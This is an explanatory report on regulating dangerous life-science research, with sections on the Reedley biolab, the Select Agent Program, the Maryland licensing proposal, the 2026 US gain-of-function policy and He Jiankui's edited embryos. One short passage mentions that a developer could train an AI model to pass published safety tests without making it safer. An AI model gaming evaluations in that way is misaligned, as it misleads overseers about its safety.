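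A customer's lawsuit exposed the Fresno site, a building inspector found the one in Reedley and a worker reported the one in Las Vegas, but laboratory regulators discovered none of them. Zhu also had more to lose from registering than most laboratory owners, because an FBI background check might have exposed his false name and the Canadian warrant. The risk of arrest would have mattered more to him than the risk of being refused registration.

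Federal agents arrested Zhu in October 2023. KTNV reported that a jury in Fresno convicted him in May 2026 on 12 counts: nine for wire fraud or conspiring to commit it, two for supplying adulterated and mislabelled medical devices, and one for lying to the FDA. All the convictions concerned the tests or his identity, and none was for possessing pathogens. His partner, Zhaoyan Wang, faces related charges but left for China shortly before Zhu's arrest.

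The court postponed Zhu's sentencing, planned for 24 August 2026, to allow a motion for a new trial, according to ABC30's *Reedley biolab case remains unresolved as Zhu sentencing is delayed* (2026). The sentencing was delayed again on 27 October, according to KMJ's *Delay in Sentencing for Man Convicted of Running Illegal Biolab in Reedley* (2026).

### Live anthrax from a registered laboratory

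Registered laboratories can also make dangerous mistakes. Dugway Proving Ground, a US Army site in Utah, sent other laboratories samples of anthrax that it had treated to kill the bacteria. In May 2015, a commercial laboratory in Maryland found live anthrax in its sample. Dugway's own tests had shown that the treatment had not fully worked, but Dugway ignored them, according to a government review that Anderson-Samways and Acharya cite. Dugway had also shipped botulinum toxin at concentrations above the permitted limit.

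The mistake bypassed the program's control over transfers. Dead anthrax is not a select agent, so a laboratory can send it without the approval that a live sample requires. The control therefore depended on Dugway's staff correctly judging whether the bacteria were dead. The Department of Health and Human Services recommended that officials consider having independent experts test such material. Anderson-Samways and Acharya suggest that Dugway might have found an outsider's results harder to ignore.

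### A precedent for AI licensing

Anderson-Samways and Acharya conclude that the Select Agent Program is a good precedent for AI licensing in some respects. Most licensing schemes control the sale or use of a finished product, but this one also covers research, because a pathogen can infect a worker or be stolen before there is a product to sell. A dangerous AI model could likewise leak during development. The program also doesn't apply to most biologists, and Anderson-Samways and Acharya would similarly limit AI licences to the highest-risk models.

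The Select Agent Program suggests that a government can employ inspectors who understand difficult science. Most inspectors have relevant advanced degrees, although some told an internal review that they needed more training. Hiring could be harder in AI, where private companies pay much more than the government.

Their favourable view of registration rests partly on interviews with three former CDC officials who had worked on the program, all of whom thought it effective. The officials know the system well, but they also helped to run it. But one of them said that most researchers avoid select agents because of the regulatory burden, and another worried that the long wait for registration could delay research on defences against disease. In surveys from 2004 and 2005, about 40 percent of select agent researchers said they had spent research money on compulsory security improvements. The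 authors think the wider evidence is contradictory on whether the rules hinder research.

The study's main criticism is that the program relies on a list of pathogens already known to be dangerous. If a scientist made an unlisted pathogen more harmful, the program would not cover the work unless it was one of a few specified experiments. The list can also be hard to apply, because biologists do not always agree on where one microbial species ends and another begins. By 2016 this uncertainty had led to the destruction of microbe collections in 13 documented cases.

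Lists make clear what laboratories must do, and they save inspectors from spending time on harmless microbes. Anderson-Samways and Acharya would therefore keep lists for known dangers but add *risk-based* rules, under which officials judge what could go wrong in a particular project.

They prefer Canada's system, which requires a licence for a much wider range of work with human pathogens. Research laboratories there must also plan for the risk that an experiment could create something more dangerous. Canada keeps a short list of especially sensitive agents, but these account for only 0.2 percent of the work it regulates.

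Canada's rules cover the risk groups to which CDC assigned the Reedley pathogens. Under a similar American law, Zhu would have needed a federal licence for samples of HIV or tuberculosis. Federal officials would have had a clear reason to close the laboratory without proving that it held Ebola, although they would still have had to find it first.

Judging the risk of each project is difficult too. In 2010 a committee of the US National Research Council considered replacing the select agent list with predictions based on a pathogen's genes. It concluded that such predictions would not be reliable enough for regulation for decades. The authors expect a similar problem with AI, since developers often cannot foresee what a new model will be able to do. They suggest pausing development where nobody can show that the risk is acceptable. Regulators could also look for warning signs such as unprecedented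 model size, which would be similar to using a compute threshold.

Published tests carry a further risk in AI because a developer could train a model to pass them without making it safer. Anderson-Samways and Acharya would keep the tests private and change them often. They are less sure when governments would adopt strict rules on AI development. The Select Agent Program reached its present form only after the attacks of 2001, and they suggest that AI regulation may also have to wait for a comparable shock.

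## Pathogen research: the Maryland licensing proposal and the US policy of 2026

The Select Agent Program controls who may hold listed pathogens, but it reviews only a few kinds of experiment. In 2007 four researchers at the University of Maryland published a plan for a much broader system, in which scientists worldwide would need a licence for certain pathogen research and a committee would have to approve each project before it started. In July 2026 the US government instead banned federal funding for the most dangerous experiments and required grant applicants to sign a statement about whether their work includes such experiments.

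### Licences for people and laboratories

*Controlling Dangerous Pathogens* (Steinbruner, Harris and colleagues, 2007) proposed a Biological Research Security System, which countries would adopt by treaty and apply to university, company and government laboratories alike. Steinbruner and colleagues were at least as worried about well-meaning scientists creating something harmful by mistake as they were about terrorism. They doubted that terrorists, who have to hide, could do the necessary basic research themselves. Terrorists would have to take it from legitimate laboratories, which made those laboratories the best place to start.

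Scientists, students and technicians doing the research would each need a personal licence. They would have to show that they were technically qualified and trained in how others might misuse their work. A past breach of safety rules could disqualify them. The licence would last up to five years, as long as the holder filed a report every year. Cleaners, secretaries and others who worked in the building would need a background check but no licence.

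The laboratory would need its own licence, which would last up to ten years unless the building changed significantly. In its application, the laboratory would name the pathogens it used and describe its safety and security measures. As in British animal research, the person, the place and the project would each need approval.

### Local, national and international review

The danger of a project would determine who reviewed it. Steinbruner and colleagues based danger on two properties of a pathogen: *transmissibility*, how easily it spreads from one host to another, and *virulence*, how badly it harms the host. In principle, reviewers could plot every pathogen on a graph of the two and treat an experiment as an arrow that might push a pathogen into a more dangerous area. But scientists had no agreed measurements even for the best-known pathogens. The authors therefore also drew up a table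 of experiments that a working scientist would recognise:

| Level of concern | Examples | Who would decide | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential | Making an unlisted pathogen more virulent or transmissible; most other work with listed pathogens | A local committee of at least five, including a member of the public | 45 days |
| Moderate | Making a listed pathogen or a related one more virulent or transmissible; adding a host's genes to it; turning it into a powder or aerosol | A national authority, advised by committees of up to 20 | 60 days |
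| Extreme | Working with smallpox, the 1918 influenza virus or agents that need the highest containment; making a listed pathogen resistant to vaccines or antibiotics; enabling an agent to infect a new host | An international authority, advised by committees of up to 15 | 45 days |

All other research would need no review. The "listed" pathogens were those on the US lists of select agents and of livestock and plant diseases. The proposal used these lists as an illustration until countries could agree on a list.

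A scientist would begin by answering an online questionnaire about the pathogen, the methods, the expected benefits, the risks and any other way of getting the same information. Reviewers would then consider six subjects: safety, the research plan, the value to public health, the value to biological defence, whether the work was needed now, and its likely impact. Each subject had a few yes-or-no questions, and too many "no" answers would produce a low rating. The proposal had no formula for combining the ratings, so a committee would still have to use its judgement.

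A local committee could approve the project, ask for changes, recommend a more secure laboratory or refer the application to the national authority. The national authority would approve a project by issuing a permit that covered only the activities described in it. For extreme projects, the international authority could require designated sites with continuous video monitoring and forbid scientists from working alone, as rules for nuclear weapons do. Scientists would report to it twice a year on their results, stocks and any safety violations.

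### The mousepox experiment

In an experiment published in 2001, Australian scientists modified the mousepox virus while trying to make mice infertile to control mouse plagues. They added a mouse gene for interleukin-4, a protein that helps regulate the immune system. The altered virus weakened the animals' defences and killed mice that were naturally resistant to mousepox and some that the scientists had vaccinated. Mousepox does not infect people, but it is related to smallpox. The result raised fears that someone could make smallpox deadlier in the same way and defeat the vaccine.

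The Maryland system would have covered this experiment. Mousepox was not a select agent, but it belongs to the same family as smallpox and monkeypox, which were both select agents when the proposal appeared. Under the proposal, any virus in a select agent's family is a related agent, and adding a host's gene to a related agent is an activity of moderate concern. Because the rule applied to the method, the scientists would have needed a permit from Australia's national authority even though they wanted to make mice infertile and had no plan to make the virus more lethal.

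The authority would have learned of the work in time to refuse it, but might well have approved it. A proposal gets a low rating for public health if the new agent does not exist in nature and is not expected to arise there. Almost any deliberately engineered virus would get that low rating, so reviewers would have learned little about this one from it. They would have had to suspect for themselves that interleukin-4 could turn a mild infection into a fatal one.

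If reviewers had approved the work, the scientists would have had to send the authority a detailed report afterwards. The authority could also have restricted publication, but only under certain conditions, including that the information was unavailable from any unprotected source and that the restriction would not seriously hinder people responsible for public health. Reviewers might have struggled to justify secrecy if other laboratories were already adding immune system genes to viruses.

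### Objections and replies

The Maryland team consulted scientists, lawyers and security experts, some of whom had major disagreements with the plan. In the proposal, the team answers several objections it expected.

One objection is that malicious people will not apply. Steinbruner and colleagues reply that honest mistakes are common enough on their own to justify independent review. They also argue that hidden work is easier to notice when everyone else discloses theirs. Officials could compare the reports of laboratories that worked together, or check a project's records against published papers and patents. Inspectors could visit, and outside organisations could pass on information. Scientists who strayed far from a plan approved at the international level could lose the right to do such work.

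This reply is convincing for people like the mousepox researchers, who worked openly and published their results, but weaker for someone with no colleagues, papers or patents to check. The proposal's list of activities also did not include merely storing unlisted pathogens such as HIV, as the Reedley laboratory did, although this can alarm people who live nearby.

Scientists also feared that regulation would interfere with their freedom to follow an idea. The authors tried to measure the burden by surveying American journal articles from 2000 to mid-2005. The system would have affected less than 1 percent of publications on bacteria, viruses or prions, but this still meant 310 facilities and 2,574 researchers:

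| Review required | Facilities | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Local only | 231 | 2,119 |
| National only | 14 | 133 |
| International only | 12 | 185 |
| More than one level | 53 | 137 |

The survey suggests that most biologists would never have to apply. It cannot show how long the others' projects would be delayed or how many they would abandon. It also leaves out commercial and secret military research that was never published in a journal.

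The proposed treaty would give the international authority a right to information directly relevant to extreme projects, even if a company claimed it was a trade secret or a government cited national security. The authors expected more resistance from companies and defence laboratories than from universities. They thought that, in the long run, preventing reviewers from abusing their power would be harder than making scientists comply. They proposed confidentiality agreements, penalties for leaks and a right to challenge the international authority's refusals in national courts.

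Critics could also say that the plan was too narrow, because some dangerous biotechnology, such as using a chemical to disrupt the immune system, involves no pathogen. Steinbruner and colleagues replied that only a highly contagious and highly virulent pathogen could harm hundreds of millions of people in a short time. They wanted to begin with such pathogens and add other research later.

The political objection was probably the most serious. In 2001 the United States had blocked a plan for checking compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, and the new proposal would have subjected countries to far more outside control. The authors acknowledged that the treaty might never happen and suggested starting with national and local rules. In their survey, about 87 percent of the affected researchers would have needed only local or national review. Those rules therefore look worthwhile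 on their own, but they would leave the few projects that most worried the authors without international review.

### The US ban on funding

On 5 May 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which restricted federal funding for *dangerous gain-of-function research*. The order defines this as research that makes an infectious agent or toxin more harmful or more transmissible. Two days later, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, stopped accepting applications for such work under its *Implementation Update*.

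A second notice, NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) of 18 June, covered projects already under way. According to the University of Maine, NIH would end support for projects run by foreign organisations in "countries of concern" or in places with inadequate oversight, and suspend the rest until a permanent policy was in place.

The government released that policy on 28 July 2026, as Cobb's *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026) reports. The document itself, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), carries the date 20 July. It replaces a 2024 policy and three older ones, and it covers work with any biological agent that can cause harm, with no list of pathogens. Research is dangerous gain-of-function research if it could have serious consequences for society and if it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk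 of achieving at least one of these results:

- making an agent's effects more harmful;
- disrupting useful immunity or making a vaccine less effective;
- making an agent resist treatment or escape detection;
- making it more stable or better able to spread;
- changing which hosts or tissues it can infect;
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
- re-creating an eradicated or extinct agent.

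The serious consequences could include a surge in hospital admissions or the loss of a major farm export. Federal agencies may not fund research that meets both parts of this definition.

They may fund *potential* dangerous gain-of-function research, which "could potentially" produce one of the seven results, after a special review. Research falls into this category if experts think there is a non-trivial chance of such a result, even if they are not confident that it will happen. Whether a project gets a review or a ban can therefore depend on whether experts see a non-trivial chance or a "substantial risk", and the policy does not quantify either.

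Even some scientists who want tighter regulation fear that this wording will make the rules harder to understand, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). But Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who writes for the campaign group Biosafety Now, praises the flexible category in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026) because no list could anticipate every experiment. He says the ban clearly covers re-creating the 1918 influenza virus and the experiments in which Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka altered bird flu. The Maryland plan would have allowed an international committee to approve work with the 1918 virus.

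Both sides are partly right. The definition clearly covers a plan to make bird flu spread between mammals. It is harder to apply to experiments like the mousepox one, because the US test depends on the likely result. A scientist who expected only infertile mice could honestly say that the project was harmless. The Maryland test depended on the method, so it would have sent the project to reviewers anyway.

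### From attestation to decision

Before applying for federal money, the *principal investigator*, the scientist responsible for the project, must decide whether the work meets either definition and confirm the answer in writing. A *negative attestation* states that the work meets neither definition. The investigator's institution must also attest that the answer is correct, and an official it appoints for this purpose must certify that every application is accurate.

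If the project may be dangerous, the investigator takes it to an *institutional review entity*, a committee of at least five people with expertise in the life sciences and no conflict of interest. The investigator and the committee must finish a first analysis of the risks and benefits before applying. They then prepare a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risks if the agency is interested in funding the work. The plan has to change the experiment so that it does not become dangerous gain-of-function research, and doing the same experiment in a safer laboratory is not enough.

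The agency passes these documents to the *independent third-party review body*, a single panel for the whole government. Its members are to include officials and experts in fields such as microbiology, medicine, ethics and law enforcement. The panel should, "to the extent practicable", make a recommendation within 90 calendar days of receiving the documents. It can aim for 30 days if the research is needed for a declared emergency or is critical to national security. The funding agency then makes the decision.

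The panel is less independent than its name suggests, since the funding agencies set it up and government officials can sit on it. But members must have no conflicts of interest, and the panel must publish an annual report on its recommendations.

If the project is funded, the institution's committee checks at least once a year that the investigator is following the plan. The investigator must stop if the risk increases. If the work may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, the investigator must stop immediately and tell the institution and the agency within 24 hours. This rule would have applied to the mousepox experiment if it had been done in the US, but only after the virus had been created.

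The policy also forbids federal funding for any life sciences research in countries of concern, or by listed institutions and individuals elsewhere abroad. It does not ban research done entirely on a computer, such as designing a virus with software, unless a listed foreign organisation or person is involved. The restrictions apply when a scientist proposes to make such a virus in a laboratory. A White House office will convene a group to monitor how AI changes this kind of research.

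### What a false attestation risks

A scientist who deliberately makes a false attestation can lose existing grants and become ineligible for federal life sciences funding for up to five years. A scientist who fails to recognise and report unexpected dangerous work can face the same penalties. The government may also treat a scientist's violation as the institution's own, so a university with hundreds of grants has a strong reason to check what its scientists sign.

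Institutions could also face claims under the False Claims Act, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026). The act lets the government recover three times its losses from anyone who obtains federal money by deception. Insiders can also sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the proceeds, so a technician who knows an attestation is false would have a financial reason to report it.

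The review panel may also audit up to 25 percent of negative attestations each year, chosen at random. Suppose a laboratory files three false ones and the panel audits the full 25 percent. Each false attestation has a 75 percent chance of escaping selection, so the chance that the panel selects at least one is:

1 − 0.75³ ≈ 58%

Selecting an attestation is not the same as seeing that it is false. Assume, purely for illustration, that an auditor recognises half of the false ones. The chance of catching any one of them is then 12.5 percent, and the chance of catching at least one of the three is:

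1 − 0.875³ ≈ 33%

The 58 percent is a maximum, because the panel can audit at most 25 percent and need not audit any. If it audited 10 percent, the two results would fall to about 27 and 14 percent. The recognition rate matters just as much. An auditor who reads only the proposal will probably miss a dangerous step that the scientist left out, but one who visits the laboratory and reads its notebooks might find it.

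The condition *p* × *F* > *g* gives an idea of how strong this deterrent is. A laboratory that receives $1 million a year in federal funding would lose $5 million under a five-year ban. With a 12.5 percent chance of getting caught, the expected penalty for one false attestation is $625,000. The audit alone would deter a calculating scientist only if lying were worth less than that. Skipping a 90-day review is probably worth less, but a large grant for prohibited research could be worth more.

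Agencies must review the attestation for every proposal they are considering for funding and look for dangerous work that the scientist did not declare. The institution will have already checked it too. But the penalties cannot deter an honest mistake, so to catch one, the government depends on a reviewer knowing something that the scientist did not.

### Deadlines and paused research

The policy gave agencies 90 days, until 18 October 2026, to create the review panel. It sets conflicting deadlines for agencies to issue the guidance that institutions need to apply the rules. One section gives them 120 days, until 17 November, and another gives them 180 days, until 16 January 2027. NIH adopted the earlier date in its notice of 28 July, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

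That notice told institutions to review and comply with the policy, but left the detailed requirements for later. Projects that NIH had flagged under the 2025 order would stay paused in the meantime. They were still paused on 3 September, according to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*. It is unclear whether, by 17 November, the agencies had issued their guidance, set up the panel or published the list of foreign organisations of concern.

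The research stays suspended until the agencies have issued their guidance and set up the review process, even if they miss the deadline. The burden of delay therefore falls on the researchers, including any whose projects the panel would approve once it could meet.

### Research without federal money

According to a footnote on the policy's first page, "additional statutory action is required" to stop all dangerous gain-of-function research in the United States. The government can attach conditions to its own grants, but it needs a law to ban work it doesn't fund. A group of agencies is to consider new regulations or legislation, including for privately funded research.

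Until then, the duties depend on where the money comes from and where the work takes place:

| Research | What the July 2026 policy requires |
|---|---|
| Federally funded | An attestation, a review of potentially dangerous work, and no funding for dangerous gain-of-function research |
| Privately funded, at an institution that receives federal life sciences money | The institution must look for dangerous or potentially dangerous work and report it to its main funding agency once a year |
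| At an institution with no federal money | Nothing; the policy encourages similar oversight and warns that ignoring it may affect future eligibility for funding |

The second group only has to notify the agency. An annual report could arrive months after an experiment has finished, and the policy does not require the institution to wait for an answer before starting work. An institution in the third group that never intends to apply for federal money has little to lose, although the select agent rules still apply to it.

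Steinbruner and colleagues wanted to avoid this situation, so they insisted that the law require review at every laboratory. They doubted that partial or optional oversight could give adequate protection.

The Risky Research Review Act, which Senator Rand Paul introduced in 2024 and again in 2025, would require agencies to get approval from an independent Life Sciences Research Security Board before funding high-risk research. The board would be stronger than the panel in the 2026 policy, which only makes recommendations and which a later administration could abolish without asking Congress. But like the policy, the bill as introduced controls only federal funding, so a company using its investors' money would not need the board's approval.

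NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), published on 19 August, proposes to replace almost 50-year-old biosafety rules that cover genetically engineered material. The new rules would also cover natural pathogens, toxins and prions that may endanger human health. They would apply to all such laboratory research at any institution that receives NIH money, including privately funded projects. If an institution did not comply, NIH could add conditions to its grants or end them.

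The draft would also turn registration into something close to licensing. At present, an institution must register its biosafety committee with NIH and send an update each year. Under the new system, according to NIH's comparison of the two sets of rules (NIH 2026), it would have to give a written assurance that it will follow the policy. No covered research could take place until NIH had approved the assurance, which would last up to four years. NIH could refuse or restrict the assurance, or withdraw its approval.

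Most higher-risk projects would then need permission from the institution's biosafety committee, for up to three years at a time. The committee would have at least five members, two of them from outside the institution. A smaller group or a single member could approve less risky work. Researchers would need NIH's approval before studying a new or emerging pathogen that had no recommended level of containment, or using weaker containment than normal for certain dangerous pathogens.

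The biosafety committee judges whether a laboratory can contain a pathogen and protect its workers, while the review under the July policy is about whether the government should pay for the experiment at all. A university with an excellent high-security laboratory might still not be allowed to use federal money to make bird flu more contagious.

The draft relies heavily on institutions to report their own problems. They would have to tell NIH within 24 hours about serious incidents, such as a possible infection or any accident in a high-containment laboratory, and send a full report within 30 days. They would also publish incident reports and committee minutes and keep them online for at least five years. They could report near misses confidentially to a new national data centre. NIH would not use these reports to punish anyone unless the incident had infected a worker or released something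 into the environment.

The public record would help outsiders notice problems at a university, but it would not exist for a company without NIH funding. NIH only encourages such companies to follow the rules, and it requested comments by 19 October 2026 on how it might persuade them to.

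## He Jiankui and the edited embryos of 2018

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, China, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. (He is his surname.) Chinese rules prohibited the experiment, but he entered it in a public register of clinical trials about 20 months after he began recruiting couples, and a journalist found the entry. The case shows what a real register achieved against unsanctioned research, and there is enough evidence to estimate what a stricter system would have done.

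He Jiankui was an associate professor at the Southern University of Science and Technology (SUSTech) and had founded a DNA-sequencing company, Direct Genomics. He used CRISPR, which Kathy Niakan had a British licence to use on embryos in the laboratory. His target was CCR5, a gene for a protein that HIV uses to infect immune cells. In the couples he recruited, only the man had HIV. Clinics can already wash a father's sperm to stop him from passing on the virus, so the edit was meant to protect the children from infection later in life.

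The twins could pass the change on to their children, which makes this *heritable* editing. *Somatic* editing changes only cells in one patient's body, and doctors are already testing it as a treatment for cancer and blood diseases.

### China's rules before 2018

China had banned heritable editing in 2003, but only in ethical guidelines on stem cell research. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* (Zou, Li and Tao, 2025) explains that many of the country's rules in this field were administrative regulations, not laws. The usual penalty was a warning or a notice of criticism, and the 2003 guidelines set no specific charge or sentence for breaking the ban. When the experiment became public, MIT Technology Review's *Chinese scientists are creating CRISPR babies* (2018) noted that the 2003 guidance might not have the force of law.

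Other measures, from 2001, required fertility clinics to set up ethics committees and obtain patients' informed consent, and measures from 2016 set out how hospitals and research institutions should review research on people. Each institution's own committee reviewed its projects. A national committee of experts only gave advice, and no national official had to see a project before it began. According to a Chinese academic whom Zou and colleagues cite, members of the institutions' committees often held other posts in the institution and had no relevant training.

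### The approval form and the eight couples

He Jiankui started the project in June 2016, according to Xinhua's *Guangdong releases preliminary investigation result of gene-edited babies* (2019). On 7 March 2017 he applied for ethics approval to the Shenzhen HarMoniCare Women and Children's Hospital. In the application, described in Cohen's *The untold story of the ‘circle of trust’ behind the world’s first* (2019), he promised babies resistant to HIV, smallpox and cholera. It carried the signatures of seven committee members. The committee's chairman, Lin Zhitong, was an administrator at the hospital and a former director of Direct Genomics.

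After the story broke, the hospital said that its committee had never held the meeting and that someone had probably forged the signatures. Investigators from Guangdong province called the certificate a fake in January 2019. China's National Health Commission (NHC 2019) said that He Jiankui had forged the documents "through other parties". Cohen pointed out that the investigators had released no proof and included no outsiders. The court later also found forgery, but the public still cannot check the evidence.

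A phone call to the hospital could have exposed a forged approval. If the signatures were genuine, the hospital would have confirmed them, and the fault would lie with a committee whose chairman had business ties to the applicant.

An AIDS support group in Beijing helped find volunteers, and the first two couples discussed the consent forms with He Jiankui on 10 June 2017. Eight couples joined in all. One withdrew, five did not conceive and two conceived. China does not allow people with HIV to have assisted reproduction, so he arranged for other people to take the volunteers' blood tests. According to the South China Morning Post's *China’s gene-editing ‘Frankenstein’ jailed for three years in modified baby case*, the court found that the doctors who implanted the embryos did not know they had been edited.

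### About 60 people outside the team

He Jiankui hid the experiment from the clinic's doctors but discussed it with many other people. Ryan Ferrell, a public relations specialist who worked for him, told Cohen that about 60 people outside the study had known about the experiment or suspected it. They included scientists in China and the United States, business executives and at least one Chinese politician.

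Several people who knew of He Jiankui's plan objected. Matthew Porteus, a Stanford University paediatrician, heard in January 2018 that an ethics panel had approved it. He spent at least half an hour explaining why the plan was wrong, and assumed he had stopped it, but the team had already tried and failed to transfer one edited embryo. Stephen Quake, who had supervised He Jiankui's research at Stanford, says he advised against the experiment and then urged his former student to follow the proper ethical and regulatory processes.

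In April 2018 Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate and adviser to Direct Genomics, received an email about the first pregnancy. He replied that he would "rather not be kept in the loop on this". *American Nobel Laureate Knew About Chinese Scientist Gene-Editing Babies* (Choi and Marchione, 2019) reports that he objected to the experiment but remained an adviser to the company.

The role of Michael Deem, He Jiankui's former doctoral supervisor at Rice University in Texas, is disputed. A video places him at the first consent meeting, although his lawyers say he did not meet the parents of the edited children. Williams, in *The US Scientists Who Knew About CRISPRed Babies*, cites a later news report that Deem regularly received data about the volunteers, which he also denies.

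A regulator needed only one of the 60 to come forward. Suppose each had an independent chance of one in 20 of reporting the experiment. The chance that at least one would do so is:

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

Yet nobody in Cohen's account alerted a regulator. The assumption of independence is probably wrong, because many of these people knew each other and could take comfort from the others' silence. The foreigners among them also had no obvious authority to report to. *International Reporting Mechanism for Unethical Germline Gene Editing Experiments Is Needed* (Schaefer, Labude and colleagues, 2020) proposed creating one.

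Chinese officials may have known too. Two people close to He Jiankui identified a "Mayor Xie" in one of his text messages as a deputy mayor of Shenzhen's Nanshan district, who did not answer requests for comment. George Church, a geneticist at Harvard University, believes the central government followed the experiment throughout. Church cites China's capacity for surveillance and how little He Jiankui did to hide the work, but offers no direct evidence.

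### The registry entry

The project appeared in the Chinese Clinical Trial Registry in November 2018. Caixin's *Researcher Dodged Questions on Ethics of Gene-Editing Experiment* (2018) reported that the entry dated the study from 7 March 2017 to 7 March 2019. The registry's rules required researchers to register before recruiting the first participant. The entry named SUSTech and the HarMoniCare hospital as the organisers and SUSTech as the source of funds or materials. Both institutions denied any knowledge of the experiment.

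The Associated Press story *First gene edited babies* reports that He Jiankui gave notice of his work on 8 November, whereas Caixin reports that on that day the registry told him the trial did not meet its requirements. By 28 November he had still not answered questions about the ethics review, consent, research design and funding. The registry rejected the application because he could not provide the participants' data for review, according to the Macau Daily Times.

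Before the rejection became known, Antonio Regalado of MIT Technology Review had found the trial documents online. He published his story on 25 November, two days before a summit on genome editing opened in Hong Kong. The documents mentioned genetic tests on fetuses as late as 24 weeks, but Regalado could not tell whether any child had been born. He Jiankui then allowed the Associated Press to publish its account of the twins, who had been born in October or early November.

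Ferrell, who did not know about the registry entry, had planned an announcement a month or two after the summit, to coincide with a scientific paper. The entry therefore brought the disclosure forward by perhaps one or two months, which was too late for the twins and for a second woman, who was already pregnant. The Chinese government stopped the work after the publicity. BioCentury's *Trial registry shows He targeting PCSK9 in human embryos* found another late entry, for a study of a different gene.

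### Conviction for illegal medical practice

On 30 December 2019, a Shenzhen court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan (about $430,000), according to Xinhua's *He Jiankui jailed for illegal human embryo gene-editing* (2019). By then the second woman had given birth, bringing the number of edited children to three. The court also convicted Zhang Renli and Qin Jinzhou, who worked at two medical institutions in Guangdong. Zhang received two years in prison and Qin a suspended sentence of 18 months. All three defendants pleaded guilty, according to *Human genome editing*.

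He Jiankui and his colleagues were convicted of practising medicine without being qualified as doctors. The court also condemned the editing, but China had no specific offence of implanting an edited embryo. Prosecutors might have found it harder to convict a qualified doctor who had done the same thing, although they could have looked for another charge.

### How journals make scientists register

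A trial registry is a public list where researchers describe a study before they know its results. Other scientists can then see whether the researchers later changed the question or failed to publish a disappointing answer. Doctors who treat patients outside a trial do not need to register, and registry staff do not usually inspect hospitals.

The pressure to register comes mainly from medical journals. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which represents several leading journals, tells its members not to publish a clinical trial unless the researchers registered it by the time the first participant enrolled. Registration takes little effort, and a researcher who skips it can lose the chance to publish years of work in a leading journal.

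In *Germline genome editing*, Kaan, Xafis and colleagues note that hundreds of other journals have voluntarily adopted the committee's recommendations. They see this as a model for governing embryo editing, because editors can apply a common standard across borders without waiting for a treaty. They also doubt that a treaty or moratorium would work, because countries can refuse to join and researchers can move to places with weaker rules. Early legislation could also lock in a scientific and ethical consensus that is still developing.

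Journals are limited as enforcers because they see a paper only after the experiment and have no hold over someone who does not want to publish. He Jiankui did want to publish, and he had a manuscript by November 2018. MIT Technology Review's *Why the paper on the CRISPR babies stayed secret for so long* (2019) reports that it remained secret for more than a year. The article describes the paper as an ethical quandary for journals. Publication would reward him, but without it other scientists could not properly examine what he had done to the children.

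### The World Health Organization's registry

The World Health Organization (WHO) set up a committee of 18 experts in December 2018 in response to the case. At its first meeting, in March 2019, the committee called for a global registry of human genome editing. Cohen reports in *WHO panel proposes new global registry for all CRISPR human experiments* that the committee's co-chair Margaret Hamburg, a former head of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), said publishers and funders should require researchers to register. The committee did not endorse a moratorium on heritable editing, though it called any clinical use "irresponsible at this time".

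WHO's *Human Genome Editing Registry*, which followed, takes its entries from an existing WHO platform that gathers data from primary registries around the world. The first phase covers clinical trials of somatic and heritable editing. A second phase is meant to add laboratory research on embryos, even when nobody intends to start a pregnancy. An entry does not mean WHO approves of the work.

The committee said that failing to register would be a "fundamental violation" of responsible science. WHO cannot fine a scientist or close a laboratory, so the duty to register is legally binding only in countries that make it so. In practice, a scientist who does not register risks criticism and, if journals and funders cooperate, losing a publication or a grant.

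WHO's *Human Genome Editing* (2021) advises the organisation to ensure that the appropriate ethics committee has approved a somatic trial before the registry includes it. The WHO committee recommended this check because some stem cell clinics had listed unproven treatments in trial registries to make them look like properly approved research, as Medical Xpress' *UN calls for global database of human gene editing research* (2021) reports.

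The check would deter a clinic that has no approval, but He Jiankui had a document with seven signatures, and a registrar who only asked for a copy would have accepted it. Someone would have had to contact the hospital to find the forgery. No one would have looked at the form until he chose to submit it.

The committee also conceded that making all studies public would not necessarily stop unprincipled scientists, and that WHO had limited ability to monitor their work because gene editing was becoming cheaper and easier. It therefore recommended a way for people to report illegal, unregistered, unethical or unsafe research. WHO could then demand that the country's authorities act, its chief scientist Soumya Swaminathan explained in *WHO details steps to ensure human gene editing is safe, ethical* (2021). WHO has no power to compel them. It promised to convene interested groups to design a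 confidential reporting system, according to Science Africa.

Informal pressure has had some success. Robin Lovell-Badge, a British geneticist on the committee, mentioned several cases in which colleagues had pressed scientists in Russia, Ukraine and Turkey not to proceed with controversial editing experiments. Those plans had become known while there was still time to object. A reporting system would be most useful for plans that only a few people know about, as in Shenzhen.

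### Four arrangements tested on one experiment

To stop He Jiankui in time, someone had to intervene before the first edited embryo was transferred to a woman, which had already happened when he visited Stanford in January 2018.

| Arrangement | When the authority would have learned | Could it have stopped the work? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary registry | November 2018, around the time of the twins' birth | No | What happened |
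| Registry enforced by journals and funders | Early 2017 if he obeyed, otherwise when he submitted a paper or sought a grant | No, but journals and funders could refuse him | Inference from his late entry and his finances |
| Project licence with criminal penalties | Before recruitment if he applied, otherwise only through an informant | Yes, once it knew | Inference from British law and his conduct |
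| Licences for clinics and laboratories | Before the first transfer, if the clinic checked his papers and the embryos | Yes, because the clinic could refuse to implant them | Inference, with evidence that weaker clinic checks failed |

The voluntary registry probably prevented later births, though it failed to protect the first three children. He Jiankui had planned to expand his work, and in August 2017 he asked an American consultant to find investors for a company that would offer "genetic medical tourism" in China or Thailand. A year later, he and John Zhang, the head of a New York fertility centre, discussed opening a clinic in China. According to one of Cohen's sources, the two men presented their ideas to officials on the island of Hainan that October. Zhang called the talks mainly academic and said the two would not collaborate further.

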